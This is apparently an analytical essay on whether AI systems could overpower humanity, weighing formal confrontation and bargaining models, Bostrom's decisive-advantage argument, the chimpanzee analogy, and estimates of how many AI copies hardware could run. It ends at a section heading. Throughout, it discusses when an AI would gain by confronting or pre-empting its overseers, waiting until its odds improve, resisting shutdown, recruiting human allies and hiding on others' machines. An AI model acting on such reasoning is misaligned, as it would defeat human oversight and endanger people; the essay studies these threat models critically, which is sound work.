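Some formal work on this conflict leaves out the possibility of defeat. Saklakov (2026), in *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question*, models an AI that can either cooperate with its overseers or confront them. While it cooperates, it receives a reward of 1 at each time step, and after each step the overseers shut it down for good with probability h. If it confronts them, it pays a one-off cost C, and from the next step it receives the reward forever. With a discount factor γ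 per step, the two choices are worth:

- cooperation: 1 / (1 − γ(1 − h))
- confrontation: γ / (1 − γ) − C

For example, if γ is 0.99 and the overseers have a 1% chance of shutting the AI down at each step, cooperation is worth 50.25 and confrontation is worth 99 − C, where C is the reward lost through confrontation. The AI gains by confronting its overseers if C is below 48.75, or about 49 steps' worth of reward. An AI with γ = 0.5 would never confront them, even if C were 0 and the chance of shutdown were 50% at each step.

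Saklakov assumes that confrontation always succeeds, to keep the analysis simple. This is the winning premise in its strongest form, so the model can show when an AI would want to fight but not whether it would win. Suppose instead that the AI succeeds with probability q and gets nothing if it fails. In the same example, confrontation pays only if

99q − C > 50.25.

If fighting costs nothing, the AI needs a better than 51% chance of success. If the cost is 20, it needs about 71%.

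The required odds also depend heavily on how patient the AI is (γ) and how likely its overseers are to shut it down. If γ rises to 0.999 and fighting carries no penalty, the AI should fight even with a 10% chance of winning, because cooperation will probably end in shutdown long before it stops caring about the future. If γ stays at 0.99 but the chance of shutdown falls to 0.1% per step, it should fight only if its odds are above 92%. A far-sighted agent that expects its operators to shut it down could therefore rationally start a contest it will probably lose. This weakens the earlier point that agents would tend to choose contests they can win.

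The possibility of defeat also gives the AI a reason to wait, because its chance of winning may rise. In Saklakov's model, an AI that is going to fight should fight immediately, because delay only exposes it to shutdown. Suppose instead that the AI has a 60% chance of winning now, γ is 0.99, the chance of shutdown is 1% per step and fighting itself carries no penalty. Waiting one step is worthwhile if its chance of winning would then be at least 60.2%. An AI whose abilities were growing quickly would often do better to cooperate for a while.

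Saklakov then lets the overseers either trust the AI or shut it down preemptively. If both sides know each other's incentives and the AI would lose nothing by confronting its overseers, peace is unstable because the overseers have reason to act first. Peace can last if confrontation would leave the AI worse off. This part of the model doesn't fit well with guaranteed success, since both sides do badly if they attack at the same time.

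If the AI could lose, people can discourage it from fighting by lowering its odds of winning, without changing what it wants. Saklakov mentions this option, though most of the paper is about giving AI systems goals that rule out confrontation. The AI would act on its own estimate of those odds, so an overconfident AI might attack anyway.

### Bargaining instead of fighting

An agent might also get much of what it wants without a fight. In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, the philosopher Goldstein uses a model that political scientists developed to explain wars between people. In this model, two sides want the same resources. They can agree to divide them, or fight for all of them and destroy some in the process.

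Let q be the AI's chance of winning and d the share of the resources that a war would destroy. War is worth q(1 − d) to the AI and (1 − q)(1 − d) to people. If the odds are even and a war would destroy 20% of the resources, each side can expect 40% from fighting, so both would prefer any deal that gave the AI between 40% and 60%. In general, the AI's share can run from q(1 − d) to 1 − (1 − q)(1 − d). (Goldstein gives the upper limit as (1 − q)(1 − d), but that is what people would get from a war, and it would leave only one possible deal in this example.) The gap between the two limits always equals d, so a more destructive war leaves more room for agreement.

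In this model, even an AI that would probably lose a war has some bargaining power. If it had a 30% chance of winning and war still destroyed 20% of the total, it could expect to get 24% by fighting and might negotiate for up to 44%.

Wars can still happen if the two sides disagree about who would win. Suppose the AI thinks it has an 80% chance, while people put their chance at 70%. The AI will not accept less than 64% of the resources and people will not accept less than 56%, so no division satisfies both. Goldstein expects such disagreements to be unusually common between people and AIs. Nobody has fought such a war, and an AI's test scores can't be converted into a chance of victory. Some people may also treat their victory as certain. They would then insist on at least 80% in this example, and the AI would prefer to fight if it thought its chance of winning was above 25%.

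A deal can also fail because neither side trusts the other to keep it. If an AI is becoming more powerful, people may expect it to demand better terms later and decide to attack while they still have the advantage. The AI may foresee this and attack first. Goldstein gives the example of a compromise over an off-switch, which would change each side's power in future negotiations.

This problem would be especially serious for a reward-seeking agent. People could offer to guarantee its reward if it left them enough energy to live on. If the agent believed them, it should probably accept, because the extra protection in Cohen's comet example added too little expected reward to justify even a one-in-a-thousand risk of defeat. But the agent would have to trust people to keep their promise as far into the future as it planned. Otherwise it would want to remove their ability to break it, which would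 require the takeover the deal was meant to prevent.

A limited fight over the reward channel could also grow into a wider one. People have often limited wars by respecting lines that both sides recognise, such as national borders or the distinction between soldiers and civilians. Goldstein points out that AI systems may have no territory or civilians of their own, and that their data centres may be inside human cities. So even if both sides wanted to fight only over the channel, they might have no obvious line to respect.

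Goldstein applies the model only to AI systems with roughly human-level power. Far stronger systems would have little to lose by fighting, and he compares them to a person stepping on an anthill. If an AI had a 99% chance of winning a war that destroyed 1% of the resources, people could keep at most about 2% in a deal. On this model, bargaining would therefore do little to protect people from an agent that is "sufficiently advanced" in Cohen's sense.

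## Does greater intelligence bring decisive power?

The 99% in the last example was an assumption. The usual argument for a number that high is that an agent far more intelligent than people would find a way to overpower them, even if it started with very little. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the best-known version of this argument in his book *Superintelligence* (2014).

### Bostrom's argument

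Bostrom defines a decisive strategic advantage as a lead in technology and other resources large enough for a project or an AI to take complete control of the world. The holder could then set up a singleton, a world order with one decision-maker at the top. Bostrom separates having this advantage from being willing to use it. Pimpale, in *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage*, would count only advantages that the holder might plausibly use, since a democracy would not kill most of humanity to defeat a rival. A reward-seeking agent has no such scruples, so the choice of definition makes little difference here.

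Bostrom lists six kinds of task at which great skill would give an AI power: making itself smarter, planning for distant goals, influencing people, breaking into computer systems, inventing technology and making money. An AI could start with just one of these skills. If it were very good at AI research, for example, it could improve itself until it was good at the other five. If it were good only at making money, it could hire people to do the rest.

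The AI also needs a lead over its rivals, and Bostrom thinks that the size of this lead depends on how fast AI improves. He describes the speed as a fraction:

rate of improvement = design effort ÷ difficulty of further improvement

Once an AI does much of its own design work, each improvement adds to the effort behind the next one. Progress then speeds up, unless the difficulty of finding further improvements grows at least as fast as that effort. This can turn a short head start into an enormous lead in ability. Suppose that two projects improve at the same rate and one is three months ahead. The leader is 2^¼, or about 1.2, times as capable as its rival if ability doubles every year, but 2¹³, or about 8,200, times as capable if ability doubles every week.

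Put as premises and a conclusion, the argument is:

1. An AI can become far better than people at the six kinds of task.
2. AI research is one of them, so the leading AI may pull away faster than anyone can catch up.
3. A large enough lead in these tasks gives a decisive strategic advantage.
4. Therefore, the first AI to pull away could dominate everyone else.

Pimpale doubts the second premise. Bostrom was writing before large language models, when many people imagined an AI that could rewrite its own code and become superintelligent within hours or weeks. Today's models need long training runs, so Pimpale expects this to take months or years. Several projects would then improve at the same time, and secrets would leak from the leader to the others.

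Researchers still disagree about how fast AI will improve. In Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), Ege Erdil gives about a 20% chance that, before 2029, a burst of self-improvement will produce AIs more competent than any human expert, while Daniel Kokotajlo puts it above 50%. Paul Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center, is closer to Kokotajlo. Mowshowitz's *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (2026) quotes him as worrying that AI development is increasingly automated, which would rapidly raise the quality and quantity of the work that goes into it.

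Even a very large lead can disappear before its holder turns it into lasting control. The United States was the only country with atomic bombs from 1945 to 1949. Some senior officers wanted to attack the Soviet Union while it had few or no bombs of its own, but Pimpale notes that the idea went no further than a strategy exercise. The Soviet Union then caught up. This is weak evidence about an AI, though, because the American government was unwilling to cause so many deaths and may have had too few bombs to win.

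Slow growth in AI capabilities would make it harder for one AI to dominate the others, but that would protect people only if some of the AIs were on their side. If ten companies each had a superintelligence and none was under control, people could lose to all of them together.

### The chimpanzee analogy

Bostrom's third premise, that a large lead in cognitive skill brings power over everyone else, needs support of its own. The most common support is a comparison with chimpanzees. AISafety.info, an introductory website on AI risk, gives a version that runs roughly as follows:

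1. People have power over chimpanzees, although chimpanzees are physically stronger.
2. People have this power because they are more intelligent.
3. A superintelligence would be more intelligent than people.
4. Therefore, a superintelligence could have power over people.

AISafety.info adds that people would win even if all the world's chimpanzees banded together and were equal to us in number.

*Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (Grace, 2022) disputes the second premise by comparing Alice, a genius in the Stone Age, with Bob, an average American today. Alice might struggle all day to get a pot of water, while Bob can order drinks from across the ocean. Bob couldn't have invented ships, refrigerators or banks, but he benefits from the discoveries of millions of other people who stored and shared what they learned. Grace thinks human-level intelligence without a culture achieves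 almost nothing, perhaps a piece of rope after millions of lifetimes.

AISafety.info imagines a war between humans and an equal number of chimpanzees. The humans would win because they would bring rifles and trucks, which no individual could have made alone. If they had to fight in a forest with no tools and no knowledge from earlier generations, the result would be much less certain, even though they would be just as intelligent.

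Grace thinks many takeover stories compare an AI with the wrong thing. Even with the help of John von Neumann, one of the greatest mathematicians of the century, the Manhattan Project took about a hundred thousand people several years to build the first atomic bombs. If an AI is somewhat smarter than a person, we should expect it to contribute somewhat more than a person. Expecting it to produce better weapons than the whole project did would overestimate it by a factor of about a hundred thousand.

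One reply is that chimpanzees have had just as long to build a culture and have built very little. Accumulating knowledge takes language, careful imitation and planning, which are mental abilities. So intelligence may have made human culture possible, even if it doesn't explain why one person is better off than another. AISafety.info defines intelligence as any traits that go into making effective decisions, which would include these abilities. But under that definition, an AI could solve very hard mathematical problems and still lack some of the intelligence that gave people their power.

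Grace herself gives a second reply. Unlike Alice, an AI can start by reading most of what people have written, and Grace's best guess is that AI systems will be better than people both at absorbing knowledge and at coordinating with one another. If culture and cooperation are the real sources of human power, AI systems may be in an even stronger position than the chimpanzee analogy suggests. But she adds that some knowledge isn't in any text, because people learn it from colleagues or because it is built into a factory's machines. She also notes that people get much of their power from their place in society, as citizens, employees or presidents, and that others can refuse to give an AI such a place.

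The analogy also provides little evidence about how large a gap in intelligence would be decisive. Human brains differ fairly little from chimpanzee brains, and some people infer that a small step beyond the human level would make a similarly large difference. Grace objects that the small change may have mattered because it allowed people to communicate, in which case such a gain could happen only once.

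In a 2023 article for *Time*, Eliezer Yudkowsky instead likened a conflict with a superintelligence to the 11th century fighting the 21st. This better illustrates a hopeless war, but the 21st century would win because of a thousand years of extra discoveries, not because its people were cleverer. The comparison therefore applies only to an AI that had made centuries' worth of discoveries before the fight began.

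### Predicting the winner but not the moves

A sceptic may ask how exactly an AI would win. Nobody can give a full answer, and defenders of the premise say that this is what we should expect. They appeal to Vinge's principle, named after the mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge:

1. In a contest too complicated for perfect play, a weaker player can't predict a stronger player's exact moves.
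2. The weaker player can still predict that the stronger one will win.
3. A struggle for control of the world is such a contest, and a superintelligence would be the stronger player.
4. Therefore, people should expect to lose even though they can't say how.

AISafety.info gives the example of playing chess against the champion Magnus Carlsen. As with Deep Blue, you can't predict his exact moves, but you can predict that he will beat you. Arbital observes that the stronger we think a chess program is, the surer we are that it will win and the less sure we are of its next move.

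A chess computer can beat people even though they could, in principle, predict its every move by working through its calculations on paper. One of Arbital's readers objected that this makes the machine faster than people rather than better. Deep Blue examined about 200 million positions per second. Someone who checked one position per second would need more than six years to reproduce one second of its computation, so the prediction would come too late to help them win.

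A more serious problem is that the confidence in the second step depends on evidence we have for chess but not for a conflict with an AI. We expect Carlsen to win because he has played thousands of recorded games, always by the same rules and with the same pieces as his opponent. We have no record of superintelligences fighting civilisations. And if Carlsen had only a king against a king and rook, his skill would be no reason to bet on him. Vinge's principle is a good answer to the objection that an AI can't win because nobody can describe how it would, but we can't use it to estimate how likely the AI is to win.

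People may also be able to predict more of an AI's moves than the chess example suggests. H. G. Wells described atomic weapons in a 1914 novel, about thirty years before anyone built one. Pimpale uses this case to argue that an early superintelligence would probably develop technologies people already expect before any that nobody has imagined. It would also have reason to use the first plan that worked, because rivals might catch up while it waited for a better one. If so, people can prepare for the most likely kinds of attack, though the AI might still combine them in a way nobody expected.

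### The number of possible strategies

AISafety.info accepts that the chess argument matters only if the contest offers a large and complicated set of strategies. Tic-tac-toe, for example, is too simple for anyone to outwit a careful opponent. The website argues that the real world is complicated enough, because an AI could compete economically, persuade people, break into computers, copy itself, develop new technology, combine these strategies, or do something nobody has thought of.

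With ten options at each of twenty steps, there are 10²⁰ possible plans, far more than a person could examine, so a better searcher might find a good plan that everyone else had missed. But a contest that can't be won can have just as many possible plans, so their number doesn't show that any of them would work. The AI would also have to recognise a good plan without trying it, which depends on how predictable the world is.

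Grace calls the room for improvement above the human level "headroom". She thinks there is probably a lot of it overall, but that it varies by task. Forks are already about 95% as good as a fork can be, so a brilliant designer could hardly improve them. Weather forecasting has plenty of headroom in theory, but small errors grow so quickly that an AI probably couldn't predict the weather much further ahead than people do.

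A player in a contest only has to be better than the opponent, so Grace expects contests to leave a lot of room to improve on human performance, which favours the AI. However, the opponent can improve too. She imagines brilliant AI prosecutors facing brilliant AI defence lawyers, with the courts convicting about as many people as before. Both sides have AI in her example, so it doesn't show that the balance would hold if one side had all the best systems.

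### Yudkowsky and Soares in 2025

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, reach a stronger conclusion than Bostrom in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, published in September 2025. They argue that if anyone builds a superintelligence with anything like current methods, everybody will die.

Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Problem* that AI progress has no reason to stop at the human level. Their main example is Go, where AI went within a year from never having won a match against even the weakest professionals to never losing one against the best. They expect general AI to pass through the human range quickly as well and to produce a superintelligence that substantially surpasses people in all capacities, "including economic, scientific, and military ones". They think such a system would very likely have the wrong goals, so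 they expect it to kill everyone.

This version relies less on one project's lead over another, because if every AI has the wrong goals and can overpower people, it doesn't matter much which company finishes first. The argument also doesn't depend on a particular plan of attack. In the book, Yudkowsky and Soares compare the outcome to an ice cube melting in hot water, which people can predict without knowing where each molecule will go.

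We know that ice melts because physicists have tested the laws of heat many times, but no similarly tested law covers contests between minds. The shorter case also depends on the word "military". If superior military capacity is part of what makes an AI a superintelligence, its victory is true by definition, as with Cohen's "sufficiently advanced" AI. Go is evidence that AI can far surpass people at a task, but DeepMind's program learned it by playing millions of games against itself, with the complete rules built in. An AI can practise taking over the world this way only in a simulation, which may be wrong.

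### Money, allies and access

An AI much more intelligent than anyone else would still have to turn that intelligence into control of things. Idle Words' *Superintelligence* (2016), a talk criticising Bostrom's book of the same title, gives the example of Stephen Hawking and his cat. Hawking was one of the most brilliant people alive, but he was almost completely paralysed, and if his cat didn't want to go into its carrier, he could not have used his intelligence to put it there.

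Hawking could have asked somebody to help, since he had money, friends and a good reputation. Grace argues that such advantages matter a great deal and that AI systems may not have them. She says the usual argument depends on a difference in intelligence eventually outweighing every other difference, and that she knows of no good reason to believe it will.

Her evidence is mostly about people. Those with an IQ of 130 seem to earn very roughly $6,000 to $18,500 a year more than people of average IQ. Elected politicians are only somewhat smarter than average, and Mensa, the society for people with high IQs, is not a major force in the world. Elephants are far more intelligent than gnats but don't rule them.

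Grace doubts the natural reply that people are all nearly equal in intelligence compared with the gap between people and a superintelligence. In chess, about 2,000 rating points separate the best players from the worst, and she cites guesses of 400 to 2,800 points between an amateur and someone who moves at random. These figures show that people can differ greatly at one skill, but they seem less useful as evidence about a machine far better than everyone at nearly everything. The salary figures have the same limitation.

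Grace also asks why the more intelligent side should gain on a side that starts with more resources. One possible reason is that it invests better. Suppose that an agent begins with a millionth of the world's wealth and increases it by 50% a year, while everyone else's grows by 3%. The agent would equal everyone else after

ln(1,000,000) / ln(1.5 / 1.03) ≈ 37 years.

If its wealth grew by only 10% a year, this would take about 210 years. A persistent advantage in growth eventually beats a head start, but the calculation assumes that the agent keeps its profits and nobody interferes. Grace points out that an AI's wages would normally go to its owner. Even if the agent kept them, people would have decades to tax or confiscate its wealth.

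In their 2025 essay "AI as Normal Technology", Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor distinguish an AI's capability from its power, meaning its ability to change its environment. People today are biologically much like their distant ancestors, but their knowledge and tools let them alter the Earth's climate. Narayanan and Kapoor count AI among these tools. In their view, a more capable AI makes its users more powerful, and it gains power of its own only if people give it power or fail to keep their own. They would rather control how much power AI gains than limit how capable it becomes.

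They also doubt that AI can greatly surpass people at every important task. They predicted that it would not do much better than trained people, especially teams with simple tools, at forecasting events such as elections or at persuading people to act against their own interests. Even if they were right about both, an AI could still be far better than people at AI research or at breaking into computers, which are also on Bostrom's list.

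Grace likewise thinks that an AI agent should be compared with a person who has the best available AI tools. She sees several advantages for the agent. Suitable tools for the person may not exist, and an agent that knows the final goal can take it into account at every step. The agent also doesn't have to stop to consult a tool, just as someone who is good at mental arithmetic doesn't need to find a calculator. This last advantage matters most in quick exchanges, since a person making one large decision has time to consult a tool.

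The comparison assumes that the tools do what their users want. If the agent's opponents rely on AI systems that also seek reward, some of those systems may work against them. Narayanan and Kapoor's distinction is also less reassuring if an agent can obtain power by deception, much as a bank manager can steal money from the vault without having any right to it.

Grace also cites large companies as a reason to doubt that power follows from ability. They pursue goals that differ from everyone else's, and they can do things that no individual could. By the reasoning that people apply to AI, companies should have taken over the world, but governments have mostly kept them under control. She anticipates the reply that companies consist of people, who can resign or report a crime. This reply seems fair, and it raises the question of whether anyone inside an AI's operation could do the same.

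Grace thinks existential risk from AI is a reasonable concern but doesn't see how anyone could find it overwhelmingly likely. She says that AI systems which together were only slightly more capable than von Neumann probably couldn't take over the world, while systems as capable as a million modern civilisations probably could. The total amount of thinking, which depends on the number of AIs and their speed, may therefore matter more than how clever any one of them is.

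### What would a more intelligent machine want?

Whether an AI could take power and whether it would want to are separate questions, and people arguing publicly in late 2026 often moved between them. The psychologist Steven Pinker has long doubted that an AI could or would take power. In *Enlightenment Now* (2018), he argued that intelligence is the ability to find means to a goal and doesn't come with a desire to dominate. People may expect the two to go together because both evolved in humans.

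Preston Estep made a similar objection in the journal *AI & Society* in 2025. He argued that many takeover stories anthropomorphize AI by giving it the motives of a living creature, and he listed ways digital AI differs from anything that evolved. For example, an engineer can stop a program and restart it later from a saved copy, so the program has less reason than an animal to treat every interruption as death.

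This is a good objection to stories in which a machine wants to rule because conquerors do. It is weaker against the argument about reward-seeking agents, which doesn't assume an instinct for survival or status. Such an agent would resist shutdown if it expected less reward afterwards. Estep's point about saved copies could still matter, since an agent that trusted people to restart it and give it its reward would lose little by being stopped. But none of this affects whether an AI that did want control could get it.

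Geoffrey Hinton, the neural-network pioneer, separates intelligence from goals, as Pinker does. In *'Sock puppets'*, Field (2026) reports that Hinton said at the Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November 2026 that being intelligent and "wanting what we want" are very different things. Pinker infers that a clever machine need not want power, while Hinton infers that it need not want what is good for people. Both inferences are sound, so we need to know which goals training actually produces. Hinton and Christiano warned at the lectures that current methods reward a high score rather than real help.

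### The argument over power in late 2026

Pinker's dispute with Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist who writes the blog *Astral Codex Ten*, was largely about power. Alexander challenged him to a public debate in September. Pinker declined in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander* (2026), where he called most doom scenarios preposterous, beginning with the one in which an AI turns human bodies into paperclips.

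Pinker, whom Alexander (2026) quotes and answers in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, objects to treating intelligence as a quantity of power that we can extrapolate from animals to people and on to an all-knowing machine. In his view, any intelligent system is a mechanism that solves some problems well and others badly, and it can know only what somebody has observed or found out by experiment. If he is right, the calculation in which an AI's ability doubles every week is meaningless, because there is no single quantity to double.

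Alexander replies that his argument requires only that GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3 in the ordinary sense of the word, that a later model will be more intelligent still, and that at some point a model will surpass people. He accepts that progress will eventually level off but sees no reason for this to happen just before the human level. He also points to a general factor in intelligence. People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, and researchers have found similar patterns in rats, primates and birds. AI models that are better at translation also tend to be better at writing sonnets and forecasting political events, often without special training.

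Alexander's view of how fast AI would improve has held up better than Pinker's. According to Alexander, Pinker doubted in 2022 that larger models would stop failing at simple arithmetic, and in 2023 that they would improve exponentially. Later models handled the arithmetic easily, and an internal OpenAI model recently solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous in mathematics. But a model that surpasses people on every test still needs a way to gain control of power stations and armies, and this part of Alexander's reply doesn't describe one. Pinker's point about observation and experiment also still holds, because a general factor in intelligence doesn't provide facts that nobody has collected.

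Pinker opened his next essay, *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (2026), published on 23 November, with part of *AI 2027*, a scenario that Alexander helped write. In it, an AI waits until people believe they have made it safe. It cures most diseases, ends poverty and surrounds people with factories before it kills them in 2030. Pinker presents the story as an example of doomsday thinking that he finds hard to believe. But the story does answer one of Grace's objections, about people refusing to give an AI money and access. People give this AI both because it is useful, and by the time it attacks, it controls most of what it needs.

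Alexander has put the chance that AI will wipe out humanity at between one in five and one in three. Pinker dismissed such figures as "moods with decimal points". Robbins (2026) quotes the phrase in *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl*, a satirical verdict on the exchange, and notes that both men think that AI is dangerous and that governments should regulate it without banning it.

Hinton's view is much closer to Alexander's. He said at the lectures that nature offers few examples of a less intelligent system controlling more intelligent ones, and he compared human oversight of AI to a five-year-old supervising a very tough adult. This pattern is weaker between people than between species. Robert Oppenheimer led the design of the atomic bomb and understood it far better than the officials who took away his security clearance in 1954, but they had the government's authority. An AI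 might be much further ahead of its overseers than Oppenheimer was of his, so his case shows only that a modest lead in intelligence isn't enough to defeat an institution.

Christiano, who gave the lectures and recently joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, defines a takeover as a situation in which AI systems pursuing their own goals "call the shots" and anyone who tried to stop them would be as helpless as an individual trying to stop the US military (quoted in Wells, 2026, *Driverless*). He puts the chance of this happening within three years at "something like a coin flip" if companies develop AI as fast as they can.

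He also described how an AI could make up for having little power of its own. *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments* (Gibbs, 2026) reports that he expects it to be able to recruit human allies and set people with conflicting goals against one another. If a government tried to shut the AI down, an ordinary person might not know whether the AI was causing the trouble or the government was abusing its power. An AI that could do this wouldn't need legal rights or much money, because it would use the power of people who had them.

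In a podcast interview a few days later, Patel's *Paul Christiano* (2026), Christiano said that the risk of a takeover in the next year was closer to 10% than to 1%, and significantly above 10% if developers took no precautions that would slow them down. He put the chance of superintelligence within a year at about one in three if nobody slowed down, and expected that people would have very little chance of competing with or controlling such systems. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, notes that Christiano was speaking as a private citizen.

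These figures allow a rough estimate of how likely he thinks an AI would be to win. If only a superintelligence could take over within the year, a total risk above 10% and a one-in-three chance of superintelligence imply a better than 30% chance that a superintelligence would take over in that time. This is the chance that it would try multiplied by the chance that it would succeed, so the chance of success must also be above 30%. It could be much higher, since an AI that was certain to win but had only a 30% chance of trying would also have a 30% chance of taking over.

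## Could AIs no smarter than people win by numbers and speed?

Christiano's estimate concerns systems far more capable than people. Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, argued in 2022 that AIs could win without being any smarter than we are. In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, an essay on his blog Cold Takes, he imagines an AI that can do anything a person could do working remotely from a computer. Its owners could run many copies, and Karnofsky thinks these could soon rival humanity in numbers and resources. He compares the copies to a huge population of skilled people on another planet trying to bring down our civilisation using only the internet.

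Karnofsky sets aside the question of why AIs would attack. He assumes that they coordinate to overthrow humanity and asks whether they would succeed.

### How many copies could the training hardware run?

Developers need far more computing power to train a model than to run one copy of it, so when training ends they have enough hardware for a great many copies. Researchers measure computing work in FLOP, which are single steps of arithmetic. Karnofsky assumes that training takes 10³⁰ FLOP and that running one copy takes 10¹⁴ FLOP per second. The computing power that went into training would then be enough for

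10³⁰ ÷ 10¹⁴ = 10¹⁶ seconds,

or about 317 million years of running time. If training took a year, the same machines could run 317 million copies at once. If it took 100 days, they could run 1.2 billion.

Several hundred million copies would be more than 100 times the size of the US armed forces, including reserves, and would equal 5% to 10% of the world's working-age population. Karnofsky expects the number to grow, because the copies could earn money to rent more hardware and find ways to run on less of it.

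Karnofsky takes his inputs from a report by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, but adjusts them for an AI that arrives fairly soon, around 2036. He assumes that running each copy takes a tenth of the computing power in the report's central estimate, which is 10¹⁵ FLOP per second. Using the central estimate with the same training run lowers the number of copies to 32 million. If training also took a tenth of the computing he assumes, the number would fall to 3.2 million. He notes that the report's central estimates for both inputs would give more copies than his own figures, but at a later date.

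### The same calculation with 2025 hardware

OpenAI had far less hardware in 2025 than Karnofsky's example requires. *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?*, by the research group Epoch AI, estimates that the machines OpenAI used to run its models could do about 10²⁵ FLOP a day. At that rate, they would need about 274 years to do 10³⁰ FLOP. They could run about 1.2 million copies if each used as much computing power as Karnofsky assumes, or about 120,000 if each used 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, Epoch AI's figure for the human brain.

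Epoch AI prefers to count the text that models produce, in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The calculation goes as follows:

1. OpenAI had the equivalent of about 480,000 H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip, for running models. Chips do much less than their maximum in practice, so this gives about 10²⁵ FLOP a day.
2. GPT-5 probably needs 100 billion to 600 billion FLOP per token, which allows 17 trillion to 100 trillion tokens a day. Figures for ChatGPT's use suggest about 20 trillion. Epoch AI combines the two methods and settles on 19 trillion.
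3. People think at about 380 words a minute, or 240,000 tokens in an eight-hour day. But GPT-5 typically needed 100,000 to 1 million tokens for software tasks that take a person an hour, according to tests by the evaluation organisation METR. By that standard, a day's work takes 800,000 to 8 million tokens.
4. With a middle value of 2.5 million tokens for a day's work, 19 trillion tokens would do the work of 7.6 million people.

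Epoch AI's own median is 7 million, with a 90% confidence interval from 400,000 to about 300 million.

Each input multiplies or divides the answer, so a tenfold change in any input changes the answer tenfold. The table shows this for the number of tokens in a day's work. The last column extends the calculation to all the AI chips operating worldwide at the end of 2025, which were equivalent to about 16 million H100s according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026).

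| Tokens for one day's work | Workers on OpenAI's hardware | Workers on all operating AI chips |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 250,000 | 76 million | 2.5 billion |
| 2.5 million | 7.6 million | 250 million |
| 25 million | 760,000 | 25 million |

The worldwide total in the middle row is close to Karnofsky's 317 million, but he expected a single developer to have enough hardware to run that many copies. These workers also work only eight hours a day, while his copies run around the clock.

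A more recent estimate, from *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* (Li and Bye, 2026), is based on the memory chips that manufacturers are likely to ship from 2025 to 2027. Those chips could run tens to hundreds of millions of agents using the most capable models. Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* gives the range as 33 million to 171 million. Each agent works day and night, or 168 hours a week, so together they would work as many hours as 140 million to 700 million full-time employees. The same hardware could run about 1.9 billion agents on DeepSeek V4 Pro, a cheaper model, so the choice of model can change the estimate more than tenfold.

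Hardware is growing fast enough that a tenfold error may not matter for long. Li calculates in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that the world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year. At that rate, it grows tenfold in about 18 months.

A bigger uncertainty is whether the copies are as capable as the people they are supposed to match. When Epoch AI gave some of its own work to Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and four other models in November 2026, none met the standard it expects of an employee. The estimates therefore measure how much work AIs could do on tasks they can already handle, but a takeover would probably also involve tasks they can't.

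### Speed

Developers can also use their hardware to run fewer copies faster. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* projects that by the end of 2027 a leading company will be able to run about a million superintelligent copies at 50 times human thinking speed, using 6% of its computing power. At that speed, even an AI no smarter than a person would get through almost a year of thinking in a week.

Faster thinking can shorten some projects more than extra workers can. Suppose a tenth of a project consists of steps that must be done in order. A million workers could finish the other nine-tenths almost at once, but the project would still take a tenth of the original time. One worker who thought 50 times faster could finish the whole project in a fiftieth of the time, provided it never had to wait for a delivery, an experiment or a reply. A July 2026 Epoch AI report by Phil Trammell raises a similar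 problem for AI research. Even with millions of virtual researchers, progress may depend on how well they can divide the work and combine the results.

### What the copies need besides numbers

A large population of AIs is a threat to humanity only if most of it is on the same side. Karnofsky discusses the objection that many companies and governments will have AI, so none of them could overpower the rest. He replies that the important comparison is between all AIs and all humans, in numbers and resources. This reply depends on his assumption that the AIs coordinate against people. If half of them helped people, the total would be a poor guide to who would win.

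The copies would also have to trust one another to keep the plot secret. Suppose each copy has a 0.1% chance of reporting the plot to its operators. With 1,000 copies, the chance that nobody reports it is about 37%. With 10,000, it is less than one in 20,000. This assumes the copies decide independently, but copies of one model might all stay silent or all report it.

Third, the AIs would need hardware, which people own. Most of the machines that OpenAI and Anthropic use belong to cloud companies, and Epoch AI estimates that one Amazon campus in Indiana and two xAI data centres in Memphis held more than 6% of the world's operating AI computing power at the end of 2025. Karnofsky accepts that if the AIs' intentions became obvious, people could attack or shut down the few places where most of the servers are. He therefore thinks the AIs would need a protected base. They might get one by recruiting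 human allies to acquire property for them, or by hiding their activity on a company's own machines.

Karnofsky considers these obstacles real but doesn't find them very comforting, because he expects businesses to put AIs in charge of more and more equipment. He also doubts that running human-level AI on only a few machines would help, because an AI that escaped would have little competition for the other machines and could copy itself onto them. But this argument holds only if the AI could escape and pay for the machines without anyone stopping it.

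### Would reward-seeking copies share an aim?

Two copies of a program can have identical code and still have different goals. In Cohen and colleagues' box-and-camera example, copies that aimed to raise the number on the box would all share that goal, but a copy that aims for its own camera to see a 1 gains nothing when another copy's camera sees one. If each copy has a separate reward channel, the motive that brings the copies into conflict with people gives them no reason to care about each other.

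The copies might cooperate anyway. Setting every copy's reward to the maximum would take almost no resources. Protecting the reward channels would take many more, but the copies could share that work. If all the channels were in one data centre, the same comet defence would protect every copy. People who might switch them all off would also be a common enemy. Developers could accidentally give the copies a common aim, for example by rewarding a whole team with a single score.

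It would be hard to get the copies to take risks for each other. A copy that people shut down during the revolt would get nothing from the others' victory unless the winners restarted it and restored its reward, so each copy would prefer the others to go first. The winners would also have reason to turn on each other, since by Cohen's reasoning a copy would take another's energy if that made its own reward channel even slightly safer. Copies that foresaw this might prefer to report the plot in exchange for a secure reward from their developers.

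A reward-seeking agent might avoid these problems by building helpers whose only aim was to protect its reward channel. It would then have to make sure the helpers had this aim, which is the same problem its developers failed to solve. Karnofsky's assumption that AIs would coordinate seems more plausible for AIs that all want the same change in the world than for AIs that each want a high reward for themselves.

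### Cheating that spreads

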